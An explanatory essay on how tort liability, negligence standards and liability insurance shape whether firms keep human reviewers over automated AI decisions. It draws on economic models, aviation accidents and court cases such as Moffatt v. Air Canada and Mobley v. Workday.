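# Liability and insurance as brakes on the deployment of autonomous AI

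## Why liability and insurance might keep humans in decisions

Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm, and liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer takes on that obligation for a fee. Companies now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make some decisions that no person checks. If a company has to pay for the harm those decisions cause, either directly or through insurance premiums, and the amount is large enough, keeping a person involved may be cheaper. That person might catch the system's errors, or might do little except reduce what the company pays in damages or premiums.

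Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay for a back operation. The refusal is a mistake: the policy covers the operation, and the patient loses the use of a leg during the months of delay. (American federal law blocks many suits of this kind over health plans that employers provide, so suppose too that the patient bought the policy privately.)

If a nurse on the insurer's staff read the records and made the decision, the insurer owes the cost of the operation because it promised to cover it in the policy. To be compensated for the harm to the leg, the patient generally has to show that somebody was careless. If the nurse was careless, the insurer pays for that harm too, because employers are liable for their staff's carelessness.

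If an AI system reads the records and drafts the refusal, and the nurse signs it, she is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can stop, the system's decision before it takes effect. The insurer still owes the patient the operation and is still legally responsible for what the nurse does. But it is harder to tell whether she was careless, because she followed a system that her employer bought and told her to use. The fault may also be one she could not see, such as software fetching the wrong patient's scan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that in such a case the legal exposure falls on the person who approves the last step, and none falls on the designer of the faulty component.

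If the insurer removes the nurse, it still owes the patient the operation. But to get compensation for the leg, the patient can no longer point to a careless employee, and has to argue that the insurer itself chose, tested or supervised the system badly, or else sue the system's developer. Developers are hard to hold liable, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and the developer's contract with the insurer only divides the loss between those two, which doesn't help the patient. So removing the nurse won't necessarily increase what the insurer pays, and might reduce it by leaving the patient with the loss.

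### Torts, premiums and exclusions

Tort law is the body of rules about paying for wrongful harm. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a patient who sues for money after a surgeon amputates the wrong leg.

Most tort suits over accidents are based on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused an injury that would not otherwise have happened. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. This matters for AI because a wrong decision about a loan or a job application causes financial loss rather than physical injury, though statutes on discrimination or consumer credit may give the people affected another way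 to sue.

The University of Iowa's *Introduction to Tort Law* lists strict liability alongside intentional and negligent torts. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Demolition with explosives is a standard example. Product liability, the liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product, is often strict. But when the defect is in the design, American courts tend to ask whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test.

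Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for torts that an employee commits within the scope of the job (Geistfeld, 2024, *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*), even if it hired and trained the employee with care. One practical reason for this rule, according to Open Casebook, is that the employee may not have enough money to compensate the victim. An AI system has no money of its own, but it is also not an employee, so the rule does not extend to it without further argument.

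Firms buy insurance against all of this. The firm pays the insurer a fee, called a premium, and the policy sets a limit on how much the insurer will pay. If the limit is $5 million, a firm that is ordered to pay $7 million in damages must pay $2 million itself. An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from the policy, so if one applies, the firm must pay the full $7 million. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that for years insurers covered AI losses under ordinary business policies because the wording didn't exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this unstated coverage "silent AI", and insurers have begun to end it.

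### The chain from autonomy to a human reviewer

The claim that liability slows the removal of people from decisions has three steps:

1. Taking people out of a decision raises the claims that a firm can expect to pay.
2. Those claims raise the firm's costs, or lead insurers to withdraw cover.
3. The cost makes the firm keep a person in the decision.

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) argues that people stay in some jobs that AI could technically do, either because the law requires a human who answers for the result or because an AI failure would cost too much. It gives the example of company audits, where AI can draft the numbers but only a chartered accountant can certify them, and the liability for a wrong certificate is severe. The certification rule requires an accountant whatever the cost, whereas liability alone would let a firm go without one if it accepted the risk of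 paying for mistakes.

Each step in the argument that liability keeps humans in decisions can fail. Removing people, for example, does not necessarily raise claims. A firm's expected claims are the number of decisions, times the error rate, times the share of errors that lead to a payment, times the average payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a health insurer makes 100,000 decisions a year, its nurses get 3% of them wrong, 1% of those errors lead to a payment, and the average payment is $50,000. The insurer would expect 30 payments totaling $1.5 million. An AI system that got 2% wrong would reduce the total to $1 million. The total would fall further if patients found it harder to prove a case when no nurse was involved.

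AI may make the pattern of losses worse. Nurses make scattered mistakes, while a fault in an AI system recurs in every file the system processes. Lyons describes a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Losses that arrive together from one cause are correlated, and an insurer with little claims history has trouble pricing them even where the average loss is low. This correlation seems a better reason to expect trouble with insurance than a general belief that AI makes more mistakes than people.

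Firms also do not always bear the cost of claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance can influence conduct only as far as liability extends. If nobody can sue over a type of harm, liability insurers have no reason to ask about it. A firm with full cover at a flat premium also has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this problem where liability does not depend on checks of what the AI system is doing. Some firms may not know that they are uninsured. Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, says that many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it. Her company hopes to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible. A firm that believes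 it still has cover won't hire a reviewer to make up for the loss of cover.

Even a firm that bears liability costs may not respond by employing a human reviewer. It can accept the costs if automation saves more, shift them to the developer by contract, or spend the money on its legal defence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that insurers and policyholders who want to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that firms then bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. There is some evidence of this in cyber insurance. A firm that does keep a reviewer may want only a signature, in which case the reviewer is a liability shield who reduces what the firm pays for harm without reducing the harm itself.

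### The pressure in the other direction

How much this brake matters depends partly on how strong the pressure is on firms to replace people with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pressure is strong and general. Economies and states serve human interests tolerably well, it says, partly because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply removes that need. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would then suffer a "significant competitive disadvantage", and states that rely on people for defence or regulation would fall behind states that don't. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

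Kulveit and colleagues list legal requirements for human oversight among the possible remedies, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more a firm gains by getting round it. They do not discuss liability or insurance. However, they observe that human labour comes with legal costs such as minimum wages and social security contributions, while AI systems bear few equivalents. Liability would be an equivalent, and it could counter the pressure to replace people. Its advantage over a mandate is that no regulator has to list the decisions that need a person, but it shares the mandate's main weakness, which is that a competitor in a country with lighter rules escapes it.

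### Moral crumple zones

A person can take part in a decision but have very little control over it. Such a person may become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

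Her aviation case is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could not work, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots had primary control and the computer no longer prevented a stall. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four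 minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the systems gave the crew, but American news outlets led with the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes the focus on the crew partly to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover itself leads to an accident, the autopilot has therefore not malfunctioned by that standard, and the failure is assigned to the pilot.

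In May 2026, 17 years after the Rio-Paris crash, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal, and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The companies had blamed pilot error. Prosecutors had concentrated on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, as The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* recounts. Both companies said they would appeal again, Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Each was fined €225,000, the legal maximum, which equals a few minutes of its revenue. A criminal fine that small gives companies almost no financial reason to avoid bad design or bad training.

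The delay fits Elish's observation about a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Software errors caused it to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are most likely to take the blame in the first days after a public accident.

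Elish, however, says outright that her subject is public perception of blame, mainly in America, and not legal liability. Blaming an employee saves an employer little in court, because the employer is liable for the employee's negligence. A human reviewer protects the firm only if her presence does something more, such as persuading a court that the firm took reasonable care or meeting a condition in an insurance policy. The person blamed may also be a customer or a driver rather than an employee, in which case the firm may not be liable for their negligence.

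### When a review is substantive

"Human in the loop" can describe both a nurse who reopens the patient's file and one who clicks through four hundred screens a day. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that people use the phrase to suggest safety without examining what the oversight consists of. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a stricter definition. An overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives a more practical list, saying that a person can be in the loop on paper while lacking the "time, expertise, evidence, authority, or incentives" to oversee the system.

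A review is substantive if the reviewer has time, information, authority and a reason to disagree, and if the review reduces errors. A sign-off that barely changes the error rate is a token review.

Lack of time is a familiar reason that human review fails. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, reports repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read, or when the AI's output is fluent enough to look right. Reviewers can also lack information, as the operators did at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979 and Elish's other main case. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps that were cooling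 the core. Reviewers also need authority. A formal right to overrule the system is worth little unless the institution will accept the consequences when somebody uses it, and *LAAF* says no design can guarantee that.

The legal exposure that keeps people in decisions may also discourage them from disagreeing with the machine. *Explainability matters* (2025) observes that following the machine's recommendation looks like the legally safer choice for a doctor. If the doctor overrules the machine and is wrong, the record shows that the doctor ignored a warning.

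Testing whether a reviewer reduces errors requires comparing the AI system's results with and without her. At the health insurer, independent doctors could judge a random sample of the system's draft refusals, then count how many wrong refusals the nurse had stopped and how many correct ones she had overturned. The override rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change or reject, is not enough to show whether errors fall, because a nurse who overturns one refusal in ten may be overturning the correct ones.

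## What economic models predict

Economists developed their models of how liability affects precautions for drivers, factories and taxis, but a firm deciding whether to have a nurse check an AI system's refusals faces much the same choice. A precaution costs money and lowers the chance of harm, and the firm that pays for it usually doesn't suffer the harm. These models can predict which way a legal rule or an insurance contract pushes a firm, but not how far, because that depends on error rates, damages and review costs, which have to be measured.

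### The barge with nobody aboard

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a dispute about an absent human attendant. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines carelessly, six barges drifted away together, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

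In the federal appeals case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, known as the Hand formula, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Strictly, the burden should be compared with the expected harm that the precaution prevents, since some harm would happen anyway. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this version as x < (p − p′)h, where x is the cost of care, p and p′ are the probabilities of harm without and with it, and h is the size of the harm.

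Hand also asked what the bargee could have done if he had been there. He could not have stopped the barges from breaking away, because the men from the tug would have ignored his protests, so his employer bore none of the loss from the collision. But he could have seen the leak and called for help, so his employer had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand declined to set a general rule that barges need attendants, and required one only during working hours in a harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. A court that treated AI reviewers the same way would ask what the particular reviewer could have caught in that kind of decision, and at what cost.

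### How much care, and how many decisions

Suppose a firm spends x on care for each decision, and the chance p(x) of a harm h falls as x rises. The expected total cost to everyone is x + p(x)h. Let x* be the spending that minimizes this total. Under strict liability the firm pays for both the care and the harm, so it spends x*. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the standard of reasonable care at x*. The firm then meets the standard, because it would owe no damages and pay only x*, whereas spending less would cost it x + p(x)h, which is more than x*. In this simple model the two rules produce the same level of care.

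Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that strict liability and negligence lead to different levels of activity. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, so he ignores them when deciding how many miles to drive and drives too much. If he is a taxi driver, his fares leave out the cost of those accidents and passengers take too many rides, whereas under strict liability the fares include that cost.

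Firms have an incentive to hand more decisions to AI systems under negligence than under strict liability. In a hypothetical case, checking an automated decision costs $5 and still leaves $10 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm automates the decision only if doing so is worth more than $15. Under negligence, a firm that does the checking isn't liable for the remaining harm, so it automates if doing so is worth more than $5, and the people affected bear the other $10. Negligence can therefore lead firms to automate too many decisions even if a reviewer checks each one.

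A further problem with negligence, which bears directly on token review, is that a court's standard can include only precautions the court can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Nobody can prove this afterwards, so the negligence rule gives the driver no reason to do it enough, while strict liability does, because he pays for whatever accidents result. Similarly, a court can see that a nurse signed the refusal, and perhaps how long the file was open on her screen, but it will struggle to establish how carefully she read it. The prediction is that a firm facing a negligence standard will do the visible part of review and skimp on the rest.

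If courts sometimes misjudge how much care a firm took, by contrast, the firm may take more care than the standard requires, to leave itself a margin. Shavell finds that this happens when the courts' errors are fairly small. Unsettled law on AI could therefore make firms keep more reviewers than a settled rule would, at least for a while, though firms put the extra care into precautions that courts can observe.

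These arguments seem to favour strict liability for automated decisions, but American courts rarely impose it outside product cases. They generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Automated refusals of medical claims would have trouble meeting the courts' test, especially as they became more common.

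### The cheapest cost avoider

Both of Shavell's rules apply to an injurer whose identity is given, but with AI there are at least two candidates, the developer and the deployer. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, propose putting the cost of accidents on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them". They measure efficiency by the sum of accident costs and avoidance costs, so some accidents are worth allowing. If nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, they would put the cost on the party that can most easily pay or persuade that avoider to act.

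When a fault in a health insurer's software fetches the wrong patient's scan, the developer can fix it once for every customer, while the insurer can only pay nurses to check each file. If the fix costs ten cents per decision and a nurse's check costs $5, the developer should bear the loss, and the sensible result is a repaired system with no nurse. This theory does not favour people over software, so a liability rule that works well may remove a human reviewer. For errors that depend on things only the insurer knows, such as how much a delay would hurt a particular patient, a reviewer may be the cheapest safeguard.

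If the law makes the wrong party liable, a contract can sometimes correct the mistake. An insurer that is liable for the developer's faults can demand a lower price or a promise to cover its losses. Shavell adds that looking for one cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, but often both have to take precautions.

### Firms that cannot pay

Everything so far assumes that the firm can pay what it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers an injurer with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. The injurer can lose only $30,000, so he treats the accident as if it did only that much harm. Shavell's other example is an electric company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may build a plant that it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

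If an AI start-up has $2 million and a fault in its system could produce $50 million in claims, it counts only 4% of the loss when deciding whether to pay for a reviewer, because it cannot pay out more than it has. This weakens the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, care only makes a payout less likely, but a firm that takes enough care owes nothing under negligence. Even a fairly poor firm therefore has a reason to meet the negligence standard, though a very poor one ignores both rules.

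A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would go toward losses they would never have had to pay. The state can make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how much care their customers take, and that it weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. Insurers can easily inspect a safety device, but it is much harder for them to see how well a power company trains its operators or how carefully a firm's reviewers read.

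### Two reasons to keep a reviewer

These results can be combined to model a firm's decision about whether to employ a reviewer. Let H be the harm from a wrong decision, p the probability of one, and s the share of the harm that the firm ends up paying. This share is usually below 100%. Some victims never sue because it would cost them more than they lost, others can't prove their case, and some firms can't pay. A denotes the AI system alone, and R denotes the system with a reviewer, who costs c per decision.

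Without a reviewer the firm expects to pay s_A·p_A·H per decision. With one it expects to pay c + s_R·p_R·H. It keeps the reviewer if the second amount is smaller, which can be rearranged as:

c < s_A(p_A − p_R)H + (s_A − s_R)p_R·H

The term with p_A − p_R is the firm's saving from the harm the reviewer prevents. The term with s_A − s_R is its saving from paying a smaller share of the harm that still happens, for instance because a court takes a human signature as evidence of reasonable care. This second saving is proportional to p_R, the error rate that remains after review, so for a given drop in the firm's share, it is larger when the reviewer misses more errors.

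In an example with invented figures, an AI system working alone gets 0.1% of decisions wrong and each error does $20,000 of harm. The expected harm is therefore $20 a decision, of which the firm pays 60%, or $12. A careful reviewer costs $5 a decision and halves the error rate, while a token reviewer costs $0.17 and cuts it only to 0.098%. The table gives the firm's total cost per decision, including the reviewer, first if the firm still pays 60% of the harm when it uses a reviewer, and then if using any reviewer lowers its share to 40%.

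| Reviewer | Expected harm | Firm's cost if the share stays at 60% | Firm's cost if the share falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $12.00 | does not apply |
| Careful | $10.00 | $11.00 | $9.00 |
| Token | $19.60 | $11.93 | $8.01 |

If the firm's share of liability stays at 60%, the careful reviewer saves it $1 and the token reviewer saves it $0.07, so the firm chooses the careful one. If having any reviewer lowers the share to 40%, the careful reviewer saves $3 and the token reviewer saves $3.99, so the firm does better with the token reviewer, who prevents almost nothing. Shifting liability accounts for $3.92 of the token reviewer's gross saving. The two reviewers are equally profitable when the share falls to about 50%, and below that the token reviewer is more profitable.

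The result depends on courts giving both reviewers the same credit. If only careful review lowered the share to 40%, the firm would save $3 with the careful reviewer and $0.07 with the token one. A liability rule can therefore produce careful review, but only if someone can distinguish it from token review.

If the AI system makes half as many errors, the expected harm falls to $10 and the firm pays $6 without a reviewer. The careful reviewer still costs $5 and again halves the errors. With her, the firm pays $8 at a 60% share of the harm and $7 at a 40% share, so it drops her in both cases. The token reviewer, who again catches one error in fifty, lowers the firm's total cost to $4.09 at a 40% share, so the firm keeps that reviewer.

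At a 60% share, the careful reviewer stops being worth her cost to the firm once the system's error rate has fallen by a sixth. At 40%, the token reviewer remains worthwhile until the error rate has fallen by about 96%. If these figures are roughly realistic, firms will give up careful review of improving systems long before they give up token review. That isn't always a loss, because once the error rate has halved, the careful reviewer costs $5 and prevents $5 of harm, so even a firm that paid for all the harm would only break even by keeping her.

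### What insurance does to the calculation

Suppose an insurer pays every claim and charges the firm a premium of $12 a decision, regardless of how much review the firm does. Even a token reviewer would then add $0.17 to the firm's costs without lowering the premium. The firm would have no financial reason to keep any reviewer, except to avoid costs that the policy does not cover, such as lost customers.

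If the premium follows expected claims, the firm again has a reason to hire a careful reviewer. At a 60% share, the insurer charges $12 without a reviewer and $6 with a careful one, so the firm saves $1 after paying her, as it did without insurance. Shavell shows that insurance does not reduce care when the insurer can observe care and price it. But an accurate premium is based on claims, which are smaller than the harm, so it passes on any biases the courts have. If a token reviewer's signature lowers claims, the premium with her falls too, to $7.84, and the firm prefers her again.

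Insurers that can't observe care usually leave part of each loss with the customer to encourage care, but this can fail here. If the premium is flat and the firm keeps 20% of every claim, a careful reviewer saves the firm at most $1.60 a decision, far less than the $5 she costs. A token reviewer who lowers the paid share to 40% saves it $0.83 and costs $0.17. Sharing the loss therefore leads the firm to hire the token reviewer, who signs off on decisions without reviewing them carefully.

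An exclusion makes the firm bear the whole $12 again. This restores the reason to employ a reviewer, which a flat premium removes, and a firm that fears one ruinous claim may pay more for the reviewer than the average saving justifies. But if the claim would exceed everything the firm owns, the firm, like Shavell's man with $30,000, has less reason to take care because it cannot lose more than it has.

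### Losses that do not average out

Insurance usually works because independent losses average out. If customers' fires are unrelated, an insurer with 10,000 policies can predict its average claim much better than one with 100. Losses from a fault in a widely used AI model are not independent, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens as a result.

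In their model there is a probability q that a common shock, such as a bad update to a shared model, hits every customer in the same period. The average claim is μ₀ without the shock and μ₁ with it. The variance of the insurer's average claim then has two parts. One comes from differences between customers within a period, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of customers N grows. The other comes from not knowing which kind of period it will be, and it doesn't depend on N at all. As N grows, the variance approaches:

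q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Suppose, as an invented example, that customers claim an average of $1,000 each in a normal year and $50,000 each in a bad one, and that one year in a hundred is bad. The average claim over all years is $1,490 per customer. The standard deviation of each year's average claim, which measures how far it tends to stray from $1,490, never falls below about $4,900, however many policies the insurer sells. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the insurer's assets per customer are below the average claim in a bad year by any fixed amount, its chance of ruin stays at least as high as the chance of a bad year as the business grows. To survive a bad year, this insurer needs about $50,000 per policy, roughly 34 times the average claim over all years.

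Insurers have to finance the capital they hold against correlated losses, so the premium for these losses can be far above the expected claims. The alternatives are low coverage limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) or a public guarantee.

This gives insurers their own reason to care about the quality of review. The lasting variance depends on the square of the gap between μ₁ and μ₀, so a reviewer who notices a shared fault early and halves the gap cuts that variance by three-quarters. A careful reviewer may therefore be worth more to an insurer than her effect on the average error rate suggests. A token reviewer approves the faulty batch and is worth nothing in the bad year. Insurers no longer have this reason to care if they exclude correlated losses.

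### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu and colleagues propose a way to price and control the risk of AI agents, systems that take actions such as editing code, changing databases or sending payments. They would price each task separately, based on the log of the agent's actions (its trace), the customer and the value of what the agent could damage. An agent that is harmless when it reads documents may cause ruinous losses when it moves money.

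In one example, an agent repairs a program and then updates a company's live database. It takes ten actions, six of which only read files. Almost all the risk comes from the ninth, the database update, which overwrites real records without a trial run, so a person who checks only that action could catch most of the risk. The estimated chance of failure is 22%, and the expected loss is $6,453. The calculated premium is $12,324, which includes a charge for extreme losses.

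Their rule is to intervene, either by human review or by first running the action in an isolated copy, when doing so is expected to reduce insured claims by at least the extra cost of intervening. The firm makes the same comparison when it chooses a reviewer, but with its own liability in place of insured claims. It has the same weakness, because an intervention that lowers claims without lowering harm would still satisfy the rule.

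In a simulation of 25,000 tasks for four types of customer, charging every customer of a product the same premium missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average. Pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. Under the uniform premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The simulated low-risk customers left, and the premium rose for those who remained.

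That improvement is less impressive than it looks because the simulation generates each trace from the same hidden failure probability that determines the true loss. The method therefore recovers a signal that the researchers put there. On 5,000 real coding traces, their score correctly identified the riskier of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accurate prices did not reduce losses. The study's intervention rule, applied to 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100, while sending 18.8% of runs to review or another control. A panel of AI models that recommended which runs to check achieved the same reduction but selected 51.3% of runs. A simple rule that stopped every dangerous type of action intervened in 25.7% of runs and left that average at about $5,000.

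These estimates use no insurance claims data, because no claims history for AI agents exists yet. Xu and colleagues calculated the dollar losses with formulas calibrated to public incidents, including 31 with known costs. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the logic of the labels more than the dollar amounts. No reviewer examined the runs. The model instead assumes that a control removes a set fraction of the expected loss for each type of customer, so the 72% depends partly on that assumption and would shrink if real reviewers missed more than assumed. Most of the runs were ordinary coding, and only 41 of the 1,000 represented financial work, where the losses are largest.

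Xu and colleagues argue that firms waste much of the benefit of automation by keeping human review as a "default liability shield". They want insurance to cover the risk so that people check only the actions where a review is worth the cost. If a review costs $80, their assumption for coding, a firm that checks 188 of every 1,000 runs spends about $15,000, compared with $80,000 for checking them all.

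Good insurance can remove the brake that liability puts on deployment. A firm that reviewed every decision because it feared a loss it couldn't price can instead pay a premium and let most decisions through. It then does fewer reviews, though these may be more substantive because they go where the expected loss is high. The scheme suits only agents with a fixed role and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent is said to have no comparable history from which to set a price. Even for narrow roles, premiums that didn't properly charge for extreme losses covered the claims in fewer than 5% of simulated portfolios. A heavy charge for those losses raised the share to about 80%, but fewer customers bought the cover.

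### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the pressure against review to grow. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. They argue that early uses of AI, such as chat and short pieces of code, spread quickly partly because a person could check the output in seconds. As agents take on longer work, there will be more tasks that AI does cheaply but nobody can afford to verify.

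Deploying AI unchecked then becomes rational for the firm even when it is bad for society. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a task is worth $16 to a firm. The AI system causes $20 of expected harm, of which the firm pays $12, and a check that halves the harm costs $12. Without the check, the firm gains $4 and society as a whole loses $4. With the check, the firm loses $2, so it runs the system unchecked. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would not do the task at all. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms bear extreme losses, along with incident reports and auditable records that would let insurers price those losses.

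They also argue that keeping a human in the loop is unstable, for two reasons that a calculation about one reviewer omits. First, people learn to judge work by doing it, and firms are automating the junior jobs in which they learn. They cite a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers, although that study was not specifically about reviewers. Second, experts train their own replacements. At the health insurer, every refusal that the nurse overturns becomes an example from which the next system can learn, which lowers the error rate and therefore the value of keeping her.

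Using a second AI system as the reviewer would make checking cheap, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. The errors that both miss would then be correlated, and insurers can least afford correlated losses. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to absorb such losses to become scarce and valuable, with "a shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans" answering for what machines produce. A person in that layer could easily be the token reviewer in the worked example, whom the firm keeps mainly because she can be held responsible.

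How soon this happens depends on whether checking stays expensive. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can assess quickly. Suppose such tools cut the cost of careful review in the worked example from $5 to $1. The careful reviewer would then save the firm $3 a decision and the token reviewer $1.91, even after the AI system's error rate has halved and even if courts give every reviewer the same credit.

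## What courts and legislatures have decided about who pays

A company that replaces an employee with an AI system generally remains responsible for what the system does. Courts and legislatures have been fairly consistent about that, but less so about when the developer must also pay and whether a person's involvement changes either company's share. So far, a person's involvement has counted most clearly in the developer's favor, although the deployer usually employs that person.

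### The airline's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt filed a claim for C$880 without a lawyer.

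In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means that it carelessly gave misleading information to someone it owed a duty of care, who reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

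On his blog, Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. But Rivers's approach is close to strict liability in practice. He did not say how much testing would have been reasonable, and he found a lack of care mainly because the chatbot was wrong and Air Canada couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another.

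Even so, the case gave Air Canada little reason to pay someone to check every chatbot reply, since correcting the chatbot once costs far less. An employee had told Moffatt in February 2023 that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

### Autonomy as a defence

Some legislatures have ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system. *Acting with AI* explains that such a defendant can't use the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A narrower rule in Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

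AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If a California health insurer removed the nurse who signed its coverage denials, it could not defend itself by saying that the software had acted alone, but the patient would still have to prove negligence. The statute therefore removes one possible legal advantage of full automation but adds little penalty for it.

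### The software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He says every application failed. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal law bans discrimination by an employer and by "any agent" of an employer, so his case depended on whether a software vendor can be an agent.

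In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's claim against Workday to proceed. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Lin found nothing in the statutes that treats delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

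She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer doesn't know about the design, so it has not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor is not an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The agency theory supports claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, even if no one intended it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate and that it was an employment agency.

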